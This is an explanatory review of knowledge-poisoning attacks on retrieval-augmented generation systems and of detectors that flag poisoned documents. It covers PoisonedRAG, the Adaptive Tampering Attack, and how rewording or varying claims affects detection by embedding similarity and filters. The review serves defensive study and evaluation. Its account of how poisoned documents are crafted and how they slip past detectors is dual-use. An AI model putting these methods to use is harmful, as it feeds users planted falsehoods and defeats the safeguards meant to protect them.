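# Language-model-varied poisoned documents and embedding-similarity detection in retrieval-augmented generation

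## How poisoned documents change a system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using documents that the system fetches for it, as well as its training. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training data stops at a certain date, and models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they lack a fact. A RAG system has a knowledge base, which is the collection of documents it can fetch from; a retriever, which picks documents for each question; and a language model, which writes the answer. Anyone who can add text to the knowledge base can therefore influence the answers. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false documents there so that the system gives a particular wrong answer.

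### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the standard attack in this field, uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. Before anyone asks the question, the system runs every document in its knowledge base through an encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, and texts of similar meaning get similar lists. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever scores each document by how close its embedding is to the question's and keeps the top few, often five. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps. In the last three, the system joins the retrieved documents to the question and passes the combined text to the language model, which writes an answer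 from that text and from what it learned in training. If one of the documents names Sam Altman as chief executive since 2019, the model will normally answer "Sam Altman".

A common score for nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

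Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the question is at (3, 4) and a document at (4, 3). The sum of the products is 12 + 12 = 24. Each embedding has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means the two point in nearly the same direction. A document at (−4, 3) is at a right angle to the question and scores 0, because −12 + 12 = 0. A document at (6, 8) points in the same direction as the question and scores 1, although its embedding is twice as long. Some retrievers skip the division and use the sum of products, called the dot product, so longer embeddings can score higher. Zou and colleagues used the dot product by default, and their attack worked about as well in most tests when they switched to cosine similarity.

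The same formula applies to two documents. Embedding-similarity detectors rely on this: they flag documents whose embeddings lie unusually close to one another.

Researchers often use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to plot embeddings with several hundred dimensions on a flat page. The method converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that one point has another as its neighbour, then arranges dots on the page to reproduce those probabilities as well as possible. Close neighbours in the full space mostly remain neighbours on the page. The size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean much less, and a different setting or random start can produce a different picture. A tight cluster of poisoned documents is a good reason to measure their similarity, but the plot itself cannot provide that measurement.

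### Who can add documents, and what they know

Many knowledge bases draw on sources that strangers can write to. Arzanipour and colleagues mention Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites, as well as private collections such as a hospital's patient records. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages, post fake news or host a malicious website, and an insider could add text to a company's private collection. Their own attack needs only a handful of documents, and they cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

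On 17 November 2026, the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a security guide for RAG systems, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. In presenting it, the agency states that attacks on the components of these systems are public and that attackers have already exploited some of them. The statement does not single out poisoned documents, but the guide covers the risks of external information sources, including how a system accesses, selects and uses them.

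In most of this research, the attacker chooses a target question and a target answer (for instance, "Tim Cook" as the chief executive of OpenAI) and plants documents meant to make the system give that answer to that question. The attacker cannot change what users type, and in Zou and colleagues' version also cannot read the knowledge base or query the system's language model. Other attackers might want the system to refuse to answer, which *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate class of attack.

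Attackers can differ in how much they know about the retriever. Zou and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and a white-box attacker as one who has its parameters, which is realistic when the system uses a publicly available retriever. Arzanipour and colleagues, by contrast, define a black-box attacker as one who can question the whole system and observe its answers, and a white-box attacker as one who may also see inside the language model. Results reported under the same label are therefore not always comparable.

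### The two conditions and PoisonedRAG

A poisoned document must meet two conditions. The first, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, is that the retriever fetches the document for the target question. The second, the generation condition, is that the model should produce the target answer when given that document alone. The reasoning is that a document that leads the model to the target answer by itself will probably still do so alongside other documents.

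In Zou and colleagues' comparisons, attacks that met only one condition rarely succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a knowledge base from Wikipedia, they planted documents that contained only the target question. These documents filled every retrieved slot, but the ASR was 3% because they contained no answer. They also tested text optimised to force the target answer without regard to retrieval. The retriever never fetched this text, and the ASR was 2%.

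PoisonedRAG meets each of the two conditions with a separate piece of text, then joins the pieces into one document. For the generation condition, the attacker has a language model write a short passage that supports the target answer. The attacker then gives a model the passage and the target question, and requests a new passage if the model does not produce the target answer. This took between one and three requests per document on average. For the retrieval condition, the black-box attacker puts the target question into the document, since no text resembles the question more closely. The white-box attacker starts from the question and replaces words, using the retriever's parameters to move the document's embedding still closer to the question's. The replacements can leave broken English in the document.

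The extra access in the white-box attack helped surprisingly little. On Natural Questions, poisoned documents filled 96% of the retrieved slots in the black-box attack and all of them in the white-box attack, but the ASR was 97% for both. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the black-box attack had the higher ASR, at 99% against 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box attack's word replacements slightly damage the meaning, and that keeping the question intact may help a poisoned document influence the model's answer as well as get retrieved.

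An attacker might want to leave out the copied question because every poisoned document for the same target would contain it. The effect of leaving it out depends on the dataset. When Zou and colleagues planted only the supporting passages, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell to 69% and the passages' share of retrieved slots fell to 48%. On HotpotQA, the passages alone still filled 99% of the slots and the attack succeeded every time.

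### Why the attack plants about five documents

A single poisoned document usually has to compete with genuine ones. The earlier version of *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this competition by fixing how many of the five retrieved documents were poisoned. The black-box results follow.

| Poisoned documents among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
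|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

MS-MARCO is a question set with a knowledge base of web pages. The attack worked about half the time with one poisoned document, and five left no genuine document to contradict it. Planting more than the retriever fetches brought no further gain, because the extra documents never reached the model. Attacks usually plant five documents because retrievers usually fetch five. Fetching more documents weakens the attack, but slowly. When the retriever fetched 50 documents on HotpotQA and only about a tenth of them were poisoned, the black-box ASR was still 41%.

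Planting five poisoned documents per question is a convention, and other attacks use fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants one document per question and outperformed existing attacks in the paper's tests. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also poison a single document, partly because planting several makes an attack easier to notice. This matters for embedding-similarity detectors because a lone poisoned document has no other poisoned documents to resemble.

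When an attacker plants several poisoned documents to support one answer to one question, their embeddings tend to lie close together even though their wording differs. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the knowledge base, and the attack success rate did not change, because the language model had phrased each passage differently. A detector therefore has to look for similar meaning, which embeddings capture.

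### The original success rates and a later test

The main PoisonedRAG results come from an earlier generation of models. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers and the attacker added five poisoned documents per question, the black-box attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The knowledge bases held 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine documents each. GPT-4 was about as vulnerable, at 97%, 93% and 92%. Each figure comes from 100 questions with short factual answers. Without any attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of them correctly.

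The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the system's reply. They counted one reply in which the system said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When they scored the replies by reading them, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

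In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a lower attack success rate (ASR) for the same black-box attack, with 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, as judged by a language model. Retrieval on Natural Questions was as successful as before, at 96%, so the difference must come from how the model used the documents or how strictly the judge assessed its answers. When they added more correct documents about each question to the knowledge base, the ASR on Natural Questions fell to 11%, and poisoned documents took only about half of the retrieved slots.

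That last result probably matters more than the difference between 97% and 62%. The standard test sets contain few documents that answer any given question, so five fabrications can easily displace them from the retrieved results. A widely documented fact should be harder to attack than an obscure one. Any ASR in this literature therefore partly reflects how much genuine text the attack had to compete with.

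### Measuring a detector

Two error rates describe how well a detector performs. The false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents that it misses. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever passes a threshold, so moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Zou and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They had to flag a large share of the genuine documents to catch most of the poisoned ones.

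Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing which documents the detector examines. The Natural Questions knowledge base contains 2,681,468 genuine documents, and an attack on 100 questions adds 500 poisoned ones. A detector that scans the whole collection with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 26,800 genuine documents to find at most 500 poisoned ones. The same rate would be much less of a problem for a detector that checks only the five documents fetched for a question.

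A false negative rate that seems tolerable can still leave a high ASR. A detector that finds four of the five poisoned documents for every question has a false negative rate of 20%. If genuine documents replace those four, the model still receives one poisoned document among five, which was enough for an ASR of 44% to 54% in the table above. A study of a defence should therefore report the ASR that remains after filtering as well as the detector's error rates.

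All of these figures also depend on whether the attacker knew about the detector. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has changed to account for a known defence. PoisonedRAG is not adaptive towards embedding-similarity detectors, because Zou and colleagues wrote each document independently and did not try to keep the embeddings apart. A detector that catches it has therefore been tested only against an attacker who was not trying to evade that detector. Security researchers usually require a stricter test, on the principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. Zou and colleagues cite the same principle to defend their white-box setting. The Adaptive Tampering Attack of August 2026 applies that stricter test to detectors that rely on similarity between poisoned documents.

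## Why poisoned documents for one question resemble each other

An attacker who wants a system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI must plant documents that discuss that job and give his name. Five such documents will have a good deal in common however the attacker writes them. In PoisonedRAG they are even more alike, because one language model writes all five passages from the same instructions. In *CleanBase*, a paper on finding poisoned documents in a knowledge base, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the similarity as deliberate. They say attackers make their documents agree because agreement raises the success rate. In PoisonedRAG the similarity is largely a by-product, since the attacker requests each passage separately and relies on randomness in the model's output for variety.

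### What the documents have in common

PoisonedRAG's passages are about 30 words long, so in the black-box version a copied ten-word question makes up about a quarter of each document. Even without the copy, the documents must be about the question's subject, or the retriever will not fetch them.

The documents must also agree on the false answer. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence that groups retrieved documents by similarity, prints the five poisoned passages for a question about what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The right answer is the world's best goalkeeper. All five passages mention the father, the year and the federation, and give the title as "World's Best Defender".

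Some of the similarity comes from having one model write every passage, rather than from the question or the answer. *TrustRAG* (2025), which presents another defence, attributes the high similarity of poisoned documents to their "shared generation process". The Schmeichel passages all open with "In 1992". Jiao and colleagues print a second set, which falsely places Macungie, Pennsylvania, in Montgomery County. Two of those passages use "nestled", two use "scenic", and two claim that people wrongly believe the town is in Lehigh County, where it actually is. An attacker could probably avoid much of this similarity by using several models or by changing the instructions for each passage.

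White-box attacks produce documents that are less alike than those from black-box attacks, even though the attacker moves every document's embedding toward the same question. Jin and colleagues point out that this optimisation does not require the documents to resemble each other. On Natural Questions, their similarity detector missed 73% of the white-box documents and only 10% of the black-box ones, although the two kinds filled almost the same share of the retrieved slots (97% and 98%). The white-box documents are probably less alike because the word replacements differ from document to document, so five copies of the question become five different strings.

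None of these researchers changed one cause while holding the others fixed. The comparison between the two versions of PoisonedRAG comes closest, and it suggests that the copied question accounts for a large part of the similarity. However, the broken English in some white-box documents may also scatter their embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the copied question.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

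Two documents can be similar in wording or in meaning, and rewording removes only the first similarity. ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. "Tim Cook now runs OpenAI" and "OpenAI's new chief executive is Tim Cook" score low on ROUGE-L, but a good encoder will give them similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* groups documents by their embeddings and also compares their wording with ROUGE-L.

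In Jin and colleagues' tests of several simple attacks, varying the wording around a fixed question and answer did little to evade detection. These attacks plant instructions to give the target answer, whereas PoisonedRAG plants false facts. In the simplest attack, all the documents for a question follow a single formula. In another, the attacker makes the documents more diverse by picking at random among three kinds of instruction, each with several phrasings. Across six knowledge bases, the detector missed an average of 0% of the documents from the first attack and 2% of those from the second. Every document still contained the target question and answer, which was evidently enough to keep the embeddings similar.

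They also tried a more thorough rewording of PoisonedRAG, in which a language model rephrased the text to make the versions as different from each other as possible while keeping their meaning. The share of poisoned documents that the detector missed rose from 6% to 20% on average, and from 10% to 41% on Natural Questions, but the detector still caught most of the documents. It is unclear how much of each document the model rephrased. The paper's main text describes rewriting whole documents, while the instructions in its appendix cover only the copied question. If the supporting passages kept their original wording, a full rewrite might have hidden more documents.

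To go further, an attacker has to vary what the documents assert. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) attribute PoisonedRAG's detectability to the similar content of its documents, and they designed their Adaptive Tampering Attack to vary both the vocabulary and the kind of falsehood. For comparison, they plotted PoisonedRAG's documents using t-SNE and reported clearly separable clusters. Other researchers have measured the similarity directly.

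### How close the documents are

Jin and colleagues used black-box PoisonedRAG to write five documents for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. They embedded the documents with Contriever-msmarco, a widely used encoder, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. Poisoned documents for the same question had consistently high similarity. The similarities between randomly chosen genuine documents varied more widely, roughly following a bell curve. Distinguishing these two groups is easy for a detector, because two documents drawn at random from 2.7 million are usually about different things. Genuine documents that answer the same question would be a harder test.

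Jiao and colleagues came closer to that harder test by comparing only documents that a retriever had fetched for the same question. They tested three attacks on three question sets, with 100 questions for each combination, for 900 cases in total. In 896 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to each other on average than to the genuine documents. In 862 cases, a clustering method put all the retrieved poisoned documents into one cluster.

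All four cases in which the poisoned documents were not closer to each other came from white-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO. Of the 38 cases in which the clustering method split the poisoned documents, 28 came from white-box PoisonedRAG and the other ten from the black-box version on MS-MARCO. The third attack, POISONCRAFT, never produced a split. It builds each document from a fixed template, common keywords and a short string optimised toward the question, so its documents share a lot of text.

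Jiao and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1 and reported the distances between embeddings. At that length, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2 (Schubert, 2021, *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*). The table gives the average distances, with the corresponding similarities in brackets. These similarities are slightly too high because the formula is for individual pairs and was applied here to averages.

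| Pairs of documents | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, POISONCRAFT | 0.26 (0.97) | 0.22 (0.98) | 0.24 (0.97) |
| Poisoned, black-box PoisonedRAG | 0.38 (0.93) | 0.35 (0.94) | 0.38 (0.93) |
| Poisoned, white-box PoisonedRAG | 0.52 (0.86) | 0.49 (0.88) | 0.52 (0.86) |
| Genuine | 0.68 (0.77) | 0.65 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.77) |

The order of the rows matches how much text the documents share. The template attack's documents are the closest together, followed by those from the attack that copies the question, and then those from the attack that replaces the question's words. Even the white-box documents are closer together than genuine documents on the same question. Their shared subject, answer and generator probably explain most of that gap.

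On MS-MARCO, the black-box documents had an average distance of 0.60 from the genuine ones, less than the 0.68 between genuine documents. They formed a tight group in the middle of the genuine documents, so a detector looking for documents far from the rest would have missed them.

The figure of 862 counts all cases in which the poisoned documents stayed together, including those where genuine documents were in the same cluster.

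### How much closeness retrieval forces

Every poisoned document has to lie close enough to the question for the retriever to fetch it. This limits how far apart two of them can be. Suppose that the retriever ranks documents by cosine similarity, and that two poisoned documents each have similarity c to the question. The angle between the question and either document is then arccos c. The two documents are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the question, and the angle between them is then twice as large. Their similarity to each other is therefore at least

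cos(2 arccos c) = 2c² − 1

Schubert derives the general rule for two documents with different similarities, a and b, to the question:

cos(x, y) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b both equal c, the right-hand side is again c² − (1 − c²) = 2c² − 1. Schubert also shows that the bound is tight, so no stronger guarantee is possible from these two similarities alone.

If both documents have a similarity of 0.9 to the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. At 0.8, the minimum is 0.28. At 0.7, it is −0.02, so the documents can be slightly more than a right angle apart and the bound is of no practical use.

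An attacker who plants five documents has somewhat less freedom than these numbers suggest, because five documents cannot all lie on opposite sides of the question from each other. Scale each embedding to length 1 and split it into a part that points toward the question, of length c, and a remainder at a right angle to it. The similarity between two documents is then

c² + (1 − c²)r

where r is the cosine of the angle between their remainders. If the remainders point in opposite directions, r is −1 and the formula gives the minimum for a pair. If they are unrelated, r is about 0 and the similarity is about c². For five documents, the average of r over all pairs cannot be lower than −1/4. To see why, scale the five remainders to length 1 and add them up. The squared length of the sum is 5 + 20 times the average r, and a squared length cannot be negative.

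| Similarity of each document to the question | Minimum for one pair | Minimum average for five documents | Similarity if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Retrieval alone probably does not explain the similarity of about 0.93 between black-box PoisonedRAG documents. To guarantee that figure for a pair, each document would need a similarity of about 0.98 to the question, and a document that contains a whole passage as well as the question probably does not get that close. If so, most of the similarity must come from what the attacker wrote, which the attacker can change without losing retrieval. The same guarantee applies to genuine documents that are equally close to the question, so the similarity that retrieval forces cannot distinguish poisoned documents from genuine ones.

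The guarantee fails for retrievers that rank by dot product, which was the default in the PoisonedRAG experiments and in those of Jin and colleagues. Schubert's inequality still holds, but a high dot product does not imply a small angle between a document and the question. For example, if the question is at (1, 0) and two documents are at (3, 4) and (3, −4), each document has a dot product of 3 with the question. Both outrank a document at (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the question but has a dot product of only 2. The retriever would fetch both, although their cosine similarity to each other is (9 − 16)/25, or −0.28, which means they are more than a right angle apart.

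The bound also holds only if the retriever and the detector use the same encoder. Jiao and colleagues retrieved documents with one encoder and grouped them with another, and documents that are close under the first can be further apart under the second.

### Why closeness to the question cannot identify poisoned documents

Even if poisoned documents must lie close to the question, flagging documents that lie suspiciously close does not work, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*. They plotted the embeddings of 100 questions together with the five most relevant genuine documents and the five most relevant poisoned documents for the questions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and plotted the first two. The poisoned documents often appeared close to the questions they targeted.

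Relevant genuine documents are also close to the question, which is why the retriever fetches them. A detector that removed the closest documents would remove some of the best evidence along with the poison. A looser threshold would keep that evidence but also let the poisoned documents through. Kim and colleagues conclude that a simple classifier based only on embeddings risks both errors, and their own detector checks for unnatural words instead.

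Their conclusion is broader than their plot supports. Their argument concerns the distance between a document and the question, but embedding-similarity detectors measure the distances between documents. Two sets of documents can be equally close to the question while the documents in one set are much closer to each other than those in the other set, as in the comparison of poisoned and genuine documents above. A two-dimensional plot also omits most of the variation in the embeddings, so documents that overlap in the plot may be separate in the full space.

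### Genuine documents that resemble each other

A detector that relies on distances between documents can flag genuine ones, because genuine documents on one subject also form groups. Encyclopaedia articles often repeat the same facts in similar words, and several news reports may cover one event. Jin and colleagues linked each document to its nearest neighbours and found some genuine documents densely connected, so they had to add a similarity threshold to avoid flagging them.

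For the question about Macungie, the retriever fetched ten documents: five poisoned ones, four genuine ones that mention Lehigh County, and an irrelevant page of apartment listings. The two most similar documents were genuine, and both describe the town as the second oldest borough in Lehigh County and a suburb of Allentown. They were 0.31 apart, while no two poisoned documents were closer than 0.35. Jiao and colleagues report that their method put every document except the listings into one cluster, which it then removed. The language model still gave the right county, although it had only the apartment listings left to read.

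The false and true documents ended up together because they are about the same town and differ mainly in the name of a county. An embedding reflects the subject of a text much more than whether the text is true. A shared false answer may therefore separate poisoned documents from genuine ones less than expected, particularly when the attacker writes about the same details as the genuine sources.

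Jiao and colleagues also tested how their defence handles genuine documents that agree with each other, without any attack. When they added reworded versions of correct passages to the retrieved documents, the defence removed 36% of the genuine documents, up from 11%. The share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 90% to 72%.

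## The Adaptive Tampering Attack and its test against SecureCollaRAG

Wang and colleagues devised the Adaptive Tampering Attack to test SecureCollaRAG, their own defence, which compares documents from several sources and discards those it scores as unreliable. The attack alters genuine documents instead of writing new ones, and it varies their claims as well as their wording because reworded documents still make the same claim. They published both the attack and the defence in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference 2026, dated April, and a freely available copy followed in August.

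The researchers report that the altered documents are harder to detect than PoisonedRAG's, and most of their measurements support this. They attribute the difference to dispersion (how far apart the poisoned documents lie in embedding space), but they did not measure it, and other properties of the documents could explain the results.

### How the attack works

The attacker gives a genuine document to a language model, which identifies its subject area, such as medicine, and proposes several kinds of alteration that suit it. Wang and colleagues list five kinds in their medical example. The attacker picks one at random, and the model alters the document in that way while keeping its structure. One clinical note might end up with a wrong diagnosis and another with a wrong test result. Because the model proposes the alterations, the attacker does not have to design a new attack for each field.

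Unlike PoisonedRAG, the attack has no target answer, so any wrong answer counts as a success. An attacker who wants a system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI could not rely on it, because the random choice might alter some other detail. Wang and colleagues concede that their documents may target a particular question less precisely than PoisonedRAG's do.

They expect the documents to escape detection partly because genuine text surrounds each falsehood and the random choice keeps any one pattern from recurring. They also say that the attacker prepares everything in advance, whereas PoisonedRAG writes its documents in real time and so leaves a timing pattern. That advantage exists only over their own version of PoisonedRAG, because in the original attack Zou and colleagues also planted the documents before anyone asked the question.

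The Adaptive Tampering Attack is adaptive only in a weak sense, because it adapts mainly to the subject area. Wang and colleagues designed it with similarity-based detection in mind, but their attacker never measures how similar the documents are, consults a detector, or revises a document that a detector would catch.

Wang and colleagues also describe the alterations in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say when presenting the design that the documents differ greatly in vocabulary and meaning, but when discussing the results they call the attack "a static method that relies on substituting a few keywords" in otherwise normal text. A document with a few substituted words keeps nearly the same embedding as the original. If most of the alterations work this way, the poisoned documents are about as far apart as the genuine documents they came from, whatever falsehoods they contain. Altered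 notes on five different patients would be well dispersed, but five altered copies of one note would be close together. An altered document would also be very close to its original if the original were still in the knowledge base.

### How SecureCollaRAG scores documents

SecureCollaRAG is for systems that draw on several independent collections, such as the records of different hospitals. It relies on the principle that information which most sources support is more credible. It handles each question in six steps:

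1. A server sends the question to every source, and each source returns the documents that match it best. In the experiments, each returned five.
2. The server builds a graph in which every document is a node, and it links two documents if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. A graph neural network gives each document a credibility score between 0 and 1.
4. If a score falls in an uncertain middle range, a language model rates how badly the document conflicts with common sense. The network then recalculates the score with this rating included.
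5. The server discards documents with low scores and passes the rest to the model that writes the answer.
6. The server updates each source's reputation according to the scores of its documents.

The similarity in the second step combines the content of two documents with their categories, such as cardiology:

similarity = α × (cosine similarity of embeddings) + (1 − α) × (similarity of categories)

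The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.7, two documents from the same category with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a combined similarity of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.86.

A graph neural network updates the numbers describing each node using the numbers describing its neighbours. This one learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each node is a document, described by twelve numbers that cover its length, keywords, category and emotional tone, the number of documents it links to, and its similarity to them. Several of these are calculated as ln(1 + x/median), where x is the document's own value and the median is taken over all the documents. A document of median length scores 0.69, one twice as long scores 1.10, and one ten times as long scores 2.40, which limits the influence of very long documents.

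Wang and colleagues intend the common-sense check to assess basic plausibility and logical consistency without specialist knowledge. It might catch a note that gives a patient's age as 300, but it could easily pass a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible.

A source's reputation changes gradually. The server mixes the old value with the average credibility of the source's latest documents:

new reputation = β × (old reputation) + (1 − β) × (average credibility)

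With β at 0.9, a source's reputation drops from 0.5 to 0.46 when the source returns documents with an average credibility of 0.1. If its documents keep scoring 0.1, its reputation approaches 0.1. The reputation also feeds into the network and affects which documents the server links, so a source with a bad record has less influence on later questions.

SecureCollaRAG therefore uses similarity differently from an embedding-similarity detector, which treats unusual closeness between documents as suspicious. Wang and colleagues trained its network on examples of genuine and poisoned documents, and the network may have learned to treat closeness as a sign that a document is genuine in some cases and poisoned in others.

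The design assumes that fewer than half of the sources are malicious and that attackers act independently. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which presents another defence that cross-checks documents, states that if attackers coordinate all the retrieved sources, the documents alone give no way to distinguish collusion from genuine agreement. Even an honest majority of sources may not be enough. Wang and colleagues split the data unevenly between sources to imitate specialised institutions, so some honest sources may have nothing relevant to a question, and a minority of malicious sources could then supply most of the documents that answer it.

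### The FilterRAG and RobustRAG baselines

Wang and colleagues compared SecureCollaRAG with two earlier defences, neither of which measures how close the documents' embeddings are to each other.

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues present FilterRAG, which looks for documents with a high concentration of words related to the question and its answer. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved document separately. FilterRAG then counts how often words related to the question or to that answer occur in the document, and divides this count by the document's number of different words. It discards the document if the result is 0.2 or more. For example, FilterRAG removes a short document with ten occurrences of related words and 25 different words, which scores 0.4, but keeps a longer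 one with ten occurrences and 70 different words, which scores 0.14.

Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter four documents per question, two of them poisoned, and kept two. With GPT-4 writing the answers, FilterRAG cut black-box PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions from 87% to 3%. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 90% to 9%, the same rate as with no poisoned documents. On MS-MARCO, raising the filter's threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the poisoned share of the kept documents from 6.5% to 23%. Lowering it to 0.1 removed nearly all the poison but reduced the share of correct answers from 84% to 62%. Edemacu and colleagues state that they did not test the method against other kinds of poisoning attack.

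RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) keeps every document but limits each one's influence. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different document or small group of documents. One version counts the keywords in these answers, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. When ten documents each produce an answer, the default settings keep a keyword if it occurs in at least two answers. Two poisoned documents that agree can therefore introduce a false keyword, which one cannot do alone. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word instead of counting keywords.

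This design allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove guarantees that hold whatever the attacker writes. With the language model Mistral-7B and one poisoned document among ten, the keyword version was guaranteed to answer correctly 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news. In a test with an actual PoisonedRAG document, it reduced the ASR from 80% to 15%. The guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned documents grows, and disappears when they make up half.

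Wang and colleagues tested RobustRAG under much harsher conditions, where nearly half of the sources could be malicious. They also applied each baseline "individually to all documents from each source". If this means that RobustRAG counted keywords within one source at a time, there would have been no genuine documents to outnumber those from a malicious source. RobustRAG's poor results may therefore be due more to the set-up than to the method.

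### The design of the experiments

The tests used Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MediNote (clinical notes) and Finance Alpaca (financial questions and answers). The models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues instructed them to use only the retrieved documents and ignore what they had learned in training. Each result comes from 50 runs of 50 questions.

To prepare the data, Wang and colleagues applied the Adaptive Tampering Attack to genuine documents, then had a model write questions that would draw out both the true and the false information. Because the questions were written afterwards, they concern the altered details. A real attacker would have to alter documents without knowing what people will ask, and many alterations would never affect an answer, so the reported success rates probably overstate how often the attack would work in practice.

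Wang and colleagues also define attack success more broadly than Zou and colleagues. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and every wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. This suits an attack without a target answer, but it also counts mistakes that poisoned documents did not cause. Under this definition, PaLM 2's ordinary mistakes on Zou and colleagues' questions would alone have produced an "attack success rate" of 17% to 30%. Wang and colleagues report no results without poisoned documents, so readers cannot subtract these mistakes. They also formally define the attacker's goal as getting the system to produce harmful or policy-violating responses, but their tests do not count such responses separately.

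The figures are more useful for comparing two attacks on the same dataset than for estimating the damage from either. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the PoisonedRAG documents may have contained the copied question, which would make them easier for a filter such as FilterRAG to catch. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), who examined 21 published evaluations of defences, including this one, in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, could not determine whether they did because they found no code for the PoisonedRAG test in the material that Wang and colleagues released.

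### Attack success with and without a defence

The table shows the ASR with DeepSeek-V3. In the top row, all the documents come from one malicious source. The other rows mix malicious and honest sources.

| Defence | MediNote, PoisonedRAG | MediNote, Adaptive Tampering | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, Adaptive Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one malicious source | 97.00% | 78.68% | 86.52% | 87.76% |
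| None, several sources | 78.80% | 32.08% | 72.92% | 65.00% |
| RobustRAG | 80.12% | 38.40% | 44.52% | 51.52% |
| FilterRAG | 8.48% | 18.24% | 18.00% | 42.36% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.24% | 5.72% | 16.12% | 27.12% |

Natural Questions provides the clearest evidence for the attack. Without a defence, the attack does slightly better than PoisonedRAG when all documents are malicious and slightly worse when honest sources contribute. Its success rate is more than twice PoisonedRAG's against FilterRAG and 11 percentage points higher against SecureCollaRAG. Since the two attacks perform similarly without a defence, the filters must be less effective against this one.

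On MediNote, the lack of a fixed answer appears to weaken the Adaptive Tampering Attack. Mixing in honest sources reduces its success rate from 79% to 32%, but reduces PoisonedRAG's only from 97% to 79%. One likely reason is that PoisonedRAG's documents support each other, while randomly altered documents contain unrelated falsehoods. The loss of precision that Wang and colleagues concede would have the same effect. An attacker who varies the claims to avoid detection may therefore lose much of the benefit of planting several documents.

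Wang and colleagues cite the MediNote results for SecureCollaRAG, 5.24% and 5.72%, as an example of the new attack being more effective. The difference of 0.48 percentage points is too small to support this. Each figure is a share of about 2,500 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

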